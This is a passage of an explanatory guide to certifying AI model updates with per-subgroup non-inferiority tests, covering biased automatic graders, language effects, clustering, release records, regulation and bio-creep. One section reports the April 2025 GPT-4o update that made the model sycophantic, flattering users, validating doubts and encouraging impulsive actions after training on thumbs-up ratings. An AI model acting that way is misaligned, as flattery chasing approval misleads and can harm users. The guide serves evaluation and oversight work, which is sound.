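as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows. Here J is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so passing at a margin of 2 points rules out only a true loss of 4.

The developer could compensate by halving the margin to 1 point, but grading errors also add noise. If the grader's errors on the two versions' answers are independent, the measured discordance rate rises from 10% to 40%. With the smaller margin and higher discordance rate, the group would need about 42,000 tasks instead of 2,630. If the developer keeps the 2-point margin, collecting more data makes a false pass more likely. The candidate with a 3-point loss passes about 6% of the time with 2,630 tasks and 42% of the time with 50,000, a sample size that automatic graders make affordable.

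All this assumes that the grader treats both versions alike. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers from either version, but the candidate writes more fluently, so the grader rejects only 70% of its incorrect answers, compared with 90% of the incumbent's. If the incumbent solves 80% of tasks and the candidate 75%, their measured success rates are 78% and 78.75%, so a 5-point loss appears as a 0.75-point gain.

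Fiedler found a larger reversal on real data. On a set of biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another, but two automatic graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. For the first grader, J was only 0.09 on the better model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Similarly, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that uncorrected 95% intervals almost always contained the true value for one pairing of grader and model, and never did for some other pairings.

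*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the measured success rate by subtracting the grader's false-acceptance rate and dividing the result by J. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, this correction made the biology comparison worse, with estimates of −33.0 and −21.8 points. Prediction-powered inference, with human grades for each model's own answers, got the direction right but overestimated the difference by a factor of about three. A developer should therefore measure J separately for each version and each group, and replace the grader where J is low.

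### Graders that are worse in some languages

A grader can work well on average and still be unreliable in one language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave automatic graders the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The graders tended to give higher scores in languages with less training data. With the same passing score for both languages, one grader accepted 23% of answers to safety questions in English and 67% in Ukrainian. A common check, which measures how often a grader picks the better of two answers, would have missed this because the grader was right 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1-mini, whose acceptance rates differed by 14 to 20 percentage points between languages.

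A grader's leniency toward a language shrinks the measured loss, even when both versions answer in that language. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of correct Welsh answers and 60% of incorrect ones. J is then 0.98 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.38, so a 5-point loss for Welsh speakers appears as 1.9 points.

A separate passing score for each language helps only if the developer can identify the language. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi text in English, and a standard tool labeled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. Using the English passing score for those prompts raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%. Prompts that mix Welsh and English could cause the same problem.

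A grader that chooses between the two versions' answers doesn't give passing scores, but it can still be biased by language. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small model as a grader by pairing good answers with deliberately damaged copies. The model preferred the good answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. When KC swapped the order of the two answers, the Swahili verdict stayed the same only 48% of the time. These figures are rough because the study used ten original answers per language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most graders also prefer English answers to those in other languages, whichever is correct. A candidate that wrongly replied to Welsh requests in English might therefore win comparisons because of its mistake.

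Both *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommend validating graders in every language they grade. Graders should also be validated in any dialect whose speakers the certificate lists as a subgroup.

### Run a version that is known to be worse

Researchers comparing a new drug with an existing one can include a placebo group to check whether their trial can detect a difference. The EMA expects the existing drug to beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. If it doesn't, the trial may also be unable to show a difference between the two drugs.

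The equivalent for a model update is to run a deliberately degraded version and confirm that it fails in every subgroup. For example, the developer can replace the incumbent's correct answers with wrong ones on 5% of a group's tasks, which creates a loss of exactly 5 points. The developer then mixes the damaged answers with the others, so graders cannot recognize them, and runs the usual analysis.

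The size of the measured loss matters, as well as whether the degraded version fails. With 2,630 tasks and a perfect grader, the interval for the loss would run from about 4.2 to 5.8 points. With a grader that has J = 0.5, the measured loss would be only about 2.5 points, but the degraded version would still fail at a 2-point margin. A developer who recorded only the failure would not learn that the grader halves every loss. In a group with 150 tasks, failure is even less informative, because most harmless candidates fail there too.

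Replacing answers tests the grading but not the choice of tasks, because the developer inserts the errors directly. To test the tasks, the developer has to use a worse model, perhaps one fine-tuned on data that weakens its Welsh, and see whether the evaluation detects the loss. An older model may fail in more realistic ways. In either case, the developer needs careful human grading of real requests to measure the true loss.

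The degraded version should be only somewhat worse than the margin allows. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested its release checks by removing key safety rules from two systems that handle support tickets. The share of tickets that met the policy fell by 97 percentage points in one system and 93 in the other, and the checks blocked both degraded versions. This confirms that the checks can catch losses this large, but doesn't show whether they can catch a 3-point loss.

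The check also covers only the faults that somebody thought to insert. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026), successive versions of an evaluation system passed all 15, 41 and 62 of their own checks, but reviewers later found nine defects across them. When the researchers recreated these defects in 16 faulty versions, three still passed until the researchers added checks for those faults. KC's automatic method of damaging answers has a similar limit. It cuts or shuffles sentences, changes numbers, removes names and adds repetition, but it doesn't produce the subtle factual errors that a new model might make.

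The developer can also compare the incumbent's results with the incumbent's past results, as the EMA asks companies to do when a trial has no placebo group. If the incumbent solved 80% of a group's tasks in the last evaluation and solves 93% now, the tasks may have become easier or the grader more lenient.

### Many tasks from one user or document

An evaluation can also measure the loss correctly but make the interval around it too narrow, because tasks from the same user or document are not independent. If each user supplies k tasks, and the results for any two tasks from the same user have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor called the design effect:

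design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

The results here are the differences between the two versions on each task, so a user whose requests are hard for both versions doesn't necessarily raise the correlation.

In the earlier example of ten tasks per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the group needs about 5,000 tasks instead of 2,630. If the developer ignores the correlation and uses 2,630, a candidate whose loss equals the 2-point margin passes about 8% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. With 100 tasks from each of 26 users, it passes about 28% of the time. Collecting more tasks from the same users soon adds little information. At this correlation, 150 users cannot provide more information than 1,500 independent tasks, however many requests they send.

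The formula assumes that every user supplies the same number of tasks and that the analyst knows ρ. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) develops a non-inferiority test that needs neither assumption. It adds up the results within each cluster, such as a user or document, and calculates the standard error from how much the clusters differ. If one user supplies several documents, the user is the cluster.

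In simulations with 50 to 200 clusters and strong, equal correlation within each, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 18% to 45% of the time. The cluster-based intervals contained it 91% to 95% of the time, with the lower figures mostly at 50 clusters. Groups with fewer than 50 users may need a stricter test.

Hong and colleagues also tested a model that recognizes physical activities from phone sensors, using recordings of 25 people. It scored 77.4 against a benchmark of 75.5. The ordinary standard error was 0.4, which made the model look clearly better than the benchmark. The cluster-based standard error was 2.0, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

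### Live experiments and guardrail metrics

A live experiment assigns users at random to the incumbent or the candidate and records what happens. It includes real requests, long pauses and effects that take weeks to appear, so it can show losses that tests on stored requests miss. But some users bear any harm the candidate does, and the experiment loses the precision gained by running both models on the same task. If each user contributes one task, certifying 20 groups at a 2-point margin requires about 336,000 users.

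Many users never report whether the assistant solved their task. The EMA warns against filling such gaps in the same way for both treatments, because this pulls the estimated difference toward zero. Suppose the true success rate is 80% for the current model and 75% for the candidate, and 70% of outcomes are missing at random for each. If the analyst fills every gap with the overall average, the 5-point loss appears as 1.5 points. Underestimating the difference would be cautious if the candidate were better, but when it is worse, it makes a harmful update more likely to be certified.

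Treating departures as failures accounts for users who visibly leave, but others may leave before the system records them. Suppose the developer assigns 50,000 users to each version but has data for all 50,000 on the incumbent and only 48,500 on the candidate. If 80% of the recorded users succeed on each version, the two look equal. But if the missing 1,500 all failed because the candidate crashed, its true success rate is 77.6%. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* counts an experiment as valid only if the planned and recorded numbers of users show no such mismatch.

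Technology companies run live experiments with guardrail metrics, which are measures that a change must not damage. Spotify (2020) describes a planning tool that requires a non-inferiority margin for every guardrail. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* also describes a weaker test, which a change passes if there is no statistical evidence of harm, but the company's main release rule requires non-inferiority.

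Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019) recommends that online experimenters choose margins using both statistical reasoning and knowledge of the business, much as drug regulators use statistical reasoning and clinical judgment. For a subgroup certificate, the developer would have to apply each guardrail to every listed group.

### When users preferred the worse version

A guardrail metric can detect only the harms it measures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

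The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests (live randomized experiments), the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its release evaluations measured it. It weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

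The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented this, because OpenAI's tests used thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which can improve when a model becomes more agreeable. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that it served users well. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

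OpenAI might have exposed the gap with little effort by running the same tests on a degraded version of the old model, one instructed to flatter users. If users had preferred it and the offline scores had stayed the same, OpenAI would have known that its tests could not detect this kind of harm. It could then have added an outcome such as the share of replies that endorse a harmful plan, and measured it on requests for personal advice. OpenAI later wrote that it had not focused on how many people used ChatGPT for such advice.

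After the episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This could delay harmless updates, because testers' unease is often vague. A developer can reduce such delays by asking uneasy testers for examples, turning those examples into new tasks, and running both versions on them before deciding.

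## Make the release decision and record it

Suppose 15 of the 20 groups in the running example have passed, and the table shows the results for the other five. The margin is 2 points for each. The 95% interval is the estimated change plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.10/n), where n is the number of tasks.

| Group | Tasks | Estimated change (points) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | +1.0 | +0.4 to +1.6 | Passes |
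| B | 5,100 | −0.5 | −1.4 to +0.4 | Passes |
| C | 5,100 | −1.5 | −2.4 to −0.6 | Undecided |
| D | 150 | +1.0 | −4.1 to +6.1 | Undecided |
| E | 2,600 | −4.0 | −5.2 to −2.8 | Loses more than the margin |

A and B pass because their lower limits are above −2. The candidate is better than the incumbent for A, because A's whole interval is above zero. It may be worse for B, but by less than 2 points.

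Group C has plenty of data, and its whole interval is below zero, so the candidate is almost certainly worse for this group. It is still unclear whether the loss exceeds 2 points. If the true loss is 1.5 points, the sample-size formula gives about 42,000 tasks for a 90% chance of passing. The developer would probably do better to spend the money for those tasks on improving the candidate.

D has the same estimate as A but only 150 tasks, so its true change could be anything from a 4-point loss to a 6-point gain. More data would help here. If the candidate has no effect on this group, about 2,630 tasks would usually be enough to certify it.

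E's whole interval is below −2, so the evidence shows a loss larger than the margin. The worst of 20 groups can look bad by chance, but E's upper limit is still −2.1 with the Bonferroni multiplier of 3.02, which corrects for this.

The candidate fails because the certificate requires every listed group to pass. It would have failed even without E. The developer cannot now remove C, D or E from the list. If it had declared D uncertified before the evaluation because 150 tasks were too few, only C and E would have blocked the certificate.

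### What the developer can do next

The default is to keep the incumbent for everyone, which needs no further test because the incumbent's difference from itself is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues stress that the developer must keep the exact incumbent, since a rebuilt or slightly altered version is a new candidate. If the incumbent's knowledge is going out of date, however, it may serve every group a little worse each month.

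The developer could instead release the candidate only to the groups that passed. Choosing groups by their results requires a correction such as Holm's. B's p-value is 0.035%, below the strictest of Holm's thresholds for 20 groups (0.125%), so A and B qualify. Some of the other 15 groups might not if they passed only narrowly. A developer that tries for a full release and then a partial one has two chances to make a false claim, which raises the limit on its error rate from 2.5% to 5%. If it plans for both attempts, it can keep the total at 2.5% by allowing 1.25% for each, and B would still qualify.

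A partial release also depends on recognizing each group's requests as they arrive. If a classifier identifies 90% of E's requests, the candidate handles the other 10%, possibly with the full 4-point loss. Users who belong to both A and E should stay on the incumbent, because A's average result may not hold for them. The developer also has to pay to run two versions, and C, D and E stay on a model that the developer will eventually stop maintaining. Letting users choose their version removes the need for a classifier, but they can choose well only if they know how the candidate performed for people like them.

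A third option is to repair the candidate and test it again. The developer has to retest all 20 groups, since a repair that helps E could harm A. This takes 5,100 fresh tasks per group, or another 102,000 in total. The developer may have no fresh tasks for D, because it has already used the 150 it had. A developer with scarce data can make only a few attempts, so it should try hard to find a candidate's weaknesses on development data first.

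Finally, the developer can release the candidate to everyone and state publicly that it failed certification. This may be the right choice if the incumbent has a serious security flaw. The statement should explain separately why certification failed for C, D and E, because "we could not certify the update for C, D and E" is true but leaves out the finding that the update harms E. For users who send 30 tasks a month and lose 10 minutes to each failed task, E's interval corresponds to a loss of about 8 to 16 minutes a month. E's users need that figure to decide whether to keep using the assistant. The developer could also offer them the incumbent for as long as it can run that model safely.

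### Should one group be able to block a release?

Suppose A has 700,000 users and E has 40,000, each with 30 tasks a month. If the estimates are right, releasing the candidate would prevent 210,000 failures a month in A and cause 48,000 in E. Each of A's users would save 3 minutes a month, while each of E's would lose 12, twice the 6 minutes the margin was meant to allow.

The case for letting E block the release is that the certificate exists to prevent this kind of trade. If a larger total gain could always justify a loss, small groups would have little protection, and the same groups might lose in update after update. Each of A's users gives up only 3 minutes a month during the delay, which ends when a repaired candidate passes. A veto also gives the developer a reason to collect data from small groups and train on it.

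The case against a veto is that it can withhold a gain much more important than 3 minutes. If the candidate gave A's users dangerous medical advice half as often as the current model does, delaying it by a few months could injure people. A veto also gives the developer a reason to list fewer groups, since each additional group can only make a release harder. And a group like D can hold up an update for everyone without any sign that the update harms it.

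The objection about D is a good reason to declare such groups uncertified in advance, but it is weak for E, where the evidence shows harm. The certificate has failed, even if the developer still releases the candidate to some or all groups. If the gain for A is urgent, the developer can often keep E on the incumbent and release the candidate to the groups that qualify. If that is impossible, someone outside the team that built the candidate should decide whether the gain justifies the harm. The developer should say in advance what would count as urgent.

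The number of good updates that a release test blocks depends heavily on how much data the test has. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an AI system that judges whether two drug products are bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs them in much the same way. Each update to the system had to pass a validation test with a limit of 5%. Of 191 updates, 47 exceeded the limit, and the test stopped all 47. It also stopped 14 of the 144 acceptable updates, or about 10%. In one sequence of updates, the five that passed raised the share of bioequivalent products that the system could approve by itself from 25.5% to 56.6%. Eight validations took only 25 seconds of computing time.

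Other release tests have blocked far more. The test in *BRIDGE* (2026) is meant to stop false improvements. In four settings, it accepted only 34% to 80% of the updates with gains above 0.005 that a naive rule accepted. However, 34% to 57% of all the updates the naive rule accepted had gains of 0.005 or less. In five of the ten runs of Zhang and colleagues' handwritten digits experiment, the proposed network failed certification even though it did no worse than the incumbent on any digit in a separate sample. Some of those five networks may well have been harmless.

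### A protocol in five stages

Zhang and colleagues set out the whole procedure in five stages:

1. Keep the exact incumbent. Before certification, define the groups, scores, margins, measure of overall benefit, sampling units (such as requests or users) and error rate.
2. Use development data to create and compare candidates. Then freeze one candidate, or a fixed set of candidates with a valid plan for testing them.
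3. Run the incumbent and the frozen candidate on the same certification tasks. Keep the task-by-task results, and note any tasks that are related across groups.
4. Apply the non-inferiority test to every group. Release the candidate if it passes. Otherwise, keep the incumbent and end the attempt.
5. Record the version selected, the test, the sample sizes and any failure. Use separate data to describe how well the model performs.

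The first stage includes a measure of overall benefit because a candidate that loses a little in every group can still pass. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to rule out an overall decline should test the overall average as one more outcome.

The last stage uses separate data so that the developer does not report inflated gains. A group with 150 tasks passes only if its estimated change is at least +3.1 points, so every certified group of that size would appear to have gained at least that much, even if the update had changed nothing. Advertising those gains would mislead users, although the certificate itself could be valid.

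The protocol's main weakness is that no one has yet used it to certify a real update. Zhang and colleagues have planned to test it on larger models but have not done so.

### What to put in the record

The record should let an outsider check the decision without relying on the developer's summary. The developer should write and date the entries on groups, margins and error rate before the evaluation.

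| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Versions | Exact identifiers for the incumbent and the candidate, with their prompts, tools and settings |
| Groups | The definition of each group, how the developer determined membership, and any groups it considered but left out |
| Margins | The outcome, margin and reason for each group |
| Error rate | The rate, the statistical test and the rule for release, including any plan for a partial release |
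| Sample sizes | The number of tasks and users in each group, and how the developer selected them |
| Exclusions | How many tasks the developer removed from each group, why, and whether it knew the results at the time |
| Results | The estimate and interval for every group, including those that failed |
| Failed attempts | Every earlier candidate tested for this release, and the data used to test it |
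| Decision | Which groups received which version, who approved this and, if the certificate failed, why they went ahead |

Exclusions need this much detail because a few of them can change the outcome. Judging from C's results, only the incumbent succeeded on about 293 tasks and only the candidate on about 217. If the developer removed 20 of the 293 as badly worded, C's lower limit would rise just above −2 and the group would pass. Those 20 might be badly worded, but so might some of the 217, so whoever removes tasks should not know which version succeeded on them.

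Failed attempts matter because each harmful candidate tested adds to the chance of a false release, even if the developer uses fresh data every time. A record that listed only the last attempt would still show a 2.5% error rate, and readers would take that figure to cover the whole process.

Zhang and colleagues report their digits experiment well. They list the results of all ten runs and publish the networks and their predictions. They also state that they designed the second set of runs after seeing the first and reused the same data, so they do not present the second set as independent confirmation.

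### What current rules require

US rules for medical devices come closest to the procedure described here. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorize a "predetermined change control plan", which lists future changes to an AI device and the tests each change must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The details below come from the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 edition takes the same general approach.

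The 2024 guidance recommends setting acceptance criteria in advance and comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not make the change. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks whether there are plans to return devices to an earlier version, and it allows changes for only certain hospitals or patients if the plan explains why. These last two provisions resemble fallback and partial release.

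The FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk groups they need to evaluate and how they will detect changes in performance for particular groups of patients, but it does not require a separate margin for each group. In one of its hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms. The manufacturer must show that the share of real emergencies detected has not fallen by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin, compared with the original device. That margin applies to patients as a whole, so the monitor could get worse for older patients and still pass.

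The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorized plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and US law prohibits shipping such devices across state lines. The FDA could therefore enforce any subgroup margins that a manufacturer wrote into its plan.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, undergoes a "substantial modification" (*Article 43*). According to *Recital 128*, this includes any change that may affect the system's compliance with the Act and any change in its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn while in use, the resulting changes are exempt if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start. Neither provision mentions subgroup results or a margin.

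This leaves it unclear how the Act would treat many ordinary updates. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that regularly retrains its hiring system on recent applications, which may slightly shift performance across demographic groups, and a vendor that replaces the underlying language model with a newer version. Whether either update is a substantial modification may depend on what the first assessment anticipated, so a provider has a reason to define the planned changes broadly. A subgroup margin in that assessment would give regulators a clearer test.

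Schnurr also describes a harm that testing only the updated system could miss. An update makes a hospital's risk-scoring system more accurate for elderly patients. A second system, which uses those scores to decide when to warn staff that a patient is deteriorating, may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it. To detect this, a certificate for the first system would need to include the warnings among its outcomes.

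As of June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has also postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for others.

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with systemic risks, meaning society-wide dangers. Companies that sign the code can skip some steps for a "similarly safe or safer model". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have independent outside experts evaluate a model unless they have already shown it to be comparably safe or cannot find suitable evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes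 comparing the model's benchmark performance and characteristics with those of a model that already complies with the code.

Like a non-inferiority claim, this is a claim that a new model is no worse than an accepted one. But it concerns systemic risk, so a model could qualify even if it served Welsh speakers much worse than before. It also requires "comparable" performance without setting a numerical margin. If regulators accepted the lack of a significant difference as proof of comparable performance, a developer could improve its chance of qualifying by running a smaller benchmark.

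## Stop small losses adding up over many updates

A certificate compares the candidate only with the version it would replace. If the developer in the running example makes ten updates, and each one lowers the success rate for Welsh speakers by just under 2 points, their rate falls from 80% to just over 60%. Medical statisticians use the term bio-creep for this kind of decline, which could occur in a series of drugs that are each tested against the one before. The 2-point margin was based on users being able to tolerate losing 6 minutes a month. With a 20-point drop, they would lose 30 × 0.20 × 10 = 60 minutes a month.

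A loss of the full 20 points is very unlikely, because a candidate that loses close to 2 points seldom passes. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger. With 10,500 tasks from a group, a candidate that is 1 point worse for that group passes the group's test 90% of the time. Ten such updates in a row would all pass about 35% of the time and leave the group 10 points worse off, even though every certificate was correct. More data makes this more likely, because the developer can more easily show that a 1-point loss is within the margin.

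One group can also decline while the average stays the same. Suppose each update moves each of the 20 groups up or down at random, with a standard deviation of half a point. After ten updates, the group that declined most would typically be about 3 points below where it started, or a little less if the certificate blocked some of the updates.

Bio-creep is different from the build-up of statistical errors over many tests. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) calculates that 100 independent certificates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, have a 99.4% chance of including at least one wrong one. Splitting a single 5% error allowance across all 100 lowers that chance to 4.9%. Making each test stricter in this way controls the build-up of errors, but it does not stop bio-creep, which can happen without any test being wrong.

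Test sets also become less reliable when the developer reuses them. A candidate may pass because earlier results on the same tasks influenced its design. Neither a stricter margin nor a comparison with older versions would correct this.

### Which earlier versions to compare with

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated ways of approving updates to software that gives a yes-or-no diagnosis. They measured sensitivity (the share of real cases that the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears), with a margin of 5 percentage points for each. An acceptable update had to be non-inferior on both measures and better on at least one. Their policies included:

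- Latest version only: approve an update if a test at the 5% level shows that it is acceptable compared with the version now in use.
- First version only: run the same test against the original version.
- All approved versions: approve an update only if it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far, with all the tests drawing on a shared error budget.

The last policy counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* previously approved version, so a gradual decline counts as an error. It limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each proposal uses part of this error budget, and that part becomes available again when the proposal leaves the window. The policy tests a proposal against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure, so each test can use the proposal's full share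 of the budget.

One simulation, run 50 times over 200 time points, was designed to cause bio-creep. Each proposed change lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Two consecutive changes therefore leave both measures 1.25 points lower. A manufacturer could produce a series like this by repeatedly making its software simpler or cheaper.

A second simulation ran for 100 time points. The proposals improved for the first 15 points, then alternated between getting worse and better every ten points. The table gives average results for both simulations, and its counts include the first version.

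| Policy | Declining proposals: versions approved | Declining proposals: final sensitivity / specificity | Rising and falling proposals: versions approved | Rising and falling proposals: final sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 78.8% / 78.7% | 1.0 | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Latest version only | 9.9 | 71.5% / 71.9% | 3.7 | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| First version only | 2.2 | 77.9% / 77.8% | 43.4 | 74.9% / 74.9% |
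| All approved versions | 2.0 | 77.8% / 78.1% | 2.9 | 79.9% / 79.9% |

When proposed updates kept getting worse, comparing each one only with the latest version led to a loss of about 7 points on each measure, more than the 5-point margin. The loss was about 1 point under the other two testing policies.

Comparing only with the first version failed in the second simulation. The software started at about 70%, so after the proposals had improved, even much weaker ones compared well with the original. The policy approved 42 updates after the first version, many of which undid earlier gains, and it ended about 5 points below the other two policies. A fixed reference limits losses from the starting point but does not protect users' later gains.

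Small losses can still add up when each new version is compared with both the original and the most recent version, as the FDA's guidance on change plans recommends for devices. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and several updates raise the success rate for Welsh speakers from 80% to 90%. If later updates each lower it by just under 2 points, every version passes the comparison with its predecessor, and also passes the comparison with the original until the rate falls below 78%. The group could lose almost 12 points before an update failed either comparison.

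### What the protection costs

A policy that requires more evidence approves good updates later. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a developer that retrained its software on a growing dataset. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95% to 96% sensitivity, because an improvement that was too small to prove at first eventually became large enough. But sensitivity over the whole period averaged 82.5% when updates had to be acceptable compared with all approved versions, 84.0% when they were compared with only the latest version, and 92.2% when all updates were approved without testing.

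A delayed approval can do more harm when each proposal builds on the version in use, because it also delays all later improvements. In a simulation of this kind, each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. The paper's text reports an average gap of 4% between the final models under the latest-version policy and one with error control. Its results table, however, shows both ending at 80.2%, with a gap of 1.3 points when averaged over time. The two figures may describe different settings, because the study tried three versions of the stricter policy.

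Under that stricter policy, the manufacturer gets more error budget whenever it proves that a version is better than the previous benchmark. If each approval added budget instead, a manufacturer could gain more by switching back and forth between two nearly identical versions.

These results assume that the comparison between any two versions stays about the same over time. To test this assumption, Feng, Emerson and Simon made each version's performance rise and fall in a regular cycle. Every proposal was worse than the current version on average, but in one setting the proposals were better at certain times. In that setting, the policy that compared updates with all approved versions approved some bad updates, and the software ended at about 63% on both measures, compared with 77% without updates. Averaged over time, the loss in sensitivity was smaller, at about 2.5 points.

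An assistant could have the same problem if the requests it receives change with the seasons. A candidate tested on students' requests during exams might pass and then do worse for the rest of the year. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest tracking a moving average for every version proposed so far and checking that the versions' ranking stays reasonably stable. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) instead assumes a limit on how much the population can change from one period to the next, which also limits how much a model's risk can rise. A developer would need good evidence for that limit before relying on it.

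Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that, even with a stable population, their policies with error budgets cannot control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. They suggest that human experts could carry out a thorough review every couple of years, while an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

### Reusing the same test tasks

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) shows how quickly a reused test set can become unreliable. The paper simulated a developer who tested 50 modifications on the same 100 cases and learned only whether each one had passed. The original model was already the best possible, so every modification was a mistake. The developer changed the weight on an irrelevant input and, if the change passed, moved the weight further in the same direction.

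With each test at the 10% level, the developer approved at least one inferior model 75% of the time. By the end, the tests appeared to show that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The developer saw only whether each model passed or failed, but that was enough to fit the model to those 100 cases.

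The simplest correction counts every test that the developer might have run. Each candidate can depend on the earlier results, so a sequence of ten pass-or-fail tests could include any of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different tests. In the running example, each test would need an error rate of 2.5%/1,023, which gives a multiplier of 4.06. A harmless candidate would then need about 7,100 tasks from a group to have a 90% chance of passing there, but the developer could reuse those tasks for all ten updates. If the developer instead used fresh tasks each time and split the 2.5% equally across the ten updates, each update would need about 4,200 tasks from the group, or 42,000 in total.

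Reuse is therefore attractive for groups with little data. Feng, Pennello and colleagues also made reuse less strict by carrying the error allowance from a successful test over to later tests. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, an average of two updates passed with the simple correction, compared with 4.5 when the allowance was carried over. Also accounting for the similarity between successive models raised the average to between 5 and 5.5.

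However, this protection works only if the developer learns only the test's overall pass or fail result. A public record with an interval for every group would reveal much more. The developer could keep those intervals private until it retires the test set, but users would have to wait for them. Old tasks may also stop resembling users' current requests. If a group sends enough requests, fresh tasks are better.

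### Rules for a series of updates

To prevent bio-creep, the developer can set a cumulative loss budget for each group, measured against the best version that group has had. This version becomes the group's reference. The developer replaces it only when a test shows that a newer version is better for the group, so small losses never lower the reference. Groups may have different references, and the developer has to keep every reference version working.

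The developer should measure the cumulative loss directly, by running the reference on the same tasks as the incumbent and the candidate. Adding up the estimates from past updates would also add up their errors. After ten updates with 5,100 tasks each, the sum would have an uncertainty of about ±2.7 points. A direct comparison on the latest 5,100 tasks would have an uncertainty of ±1.2 points, even if the discordance rate between the candidate and the older reference had grown to 20%.

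Suppose the budget for Welsh speakers is 3 points in total, in addition to the 2-point margin for each update. At a discordance rate of 20%, the developer needs the following number of tasks for a 90% chance of passing the cumulative test:

| True loss from the reference | Left in the budget | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3 points | 2,330 |
| 1 point | 2 points | 5,250 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 21,000 |

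As a group's cumulative loss approaches its limit, further updates become harder to certify, and the developer has more reason to recover what the group has lost. The limit can block a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, because the incumbent has already used up most of the allowed loss. Some delay is unavoidable if the limit is enforced. Adding the cumulative test doesn't require a stricter error rate, because every group has to pass it in addition to the other tests.

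A developer should set the budget by the same reasoning as the margin. If Welsh speakers meant that they could tolerate losing 6 minutes a month in total, the budget should be 2 points, not 3. A developer that wants a larger budget should ask users whether they could tolerate the larger loss.

The series also needs an error budget. If the total is 2.5%, a developer that plans ten updates can test each at 0.25%. A developer that does not know how many updates there will be can use a schedule that Dubey and Huo describe, in which update number *r* receives 6/(π²*r*²) of the total. These shares never add up to more than 1, however long the series continues. Under this schedule, the first update gets 1.52% and the tenth gets 0.015%. In the running example, the number of tasks needed for a 90% chance of passing in one group would rise from about 3,000 for the first update to 6,000 for the tenth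 and 8,900 for the hundredth.

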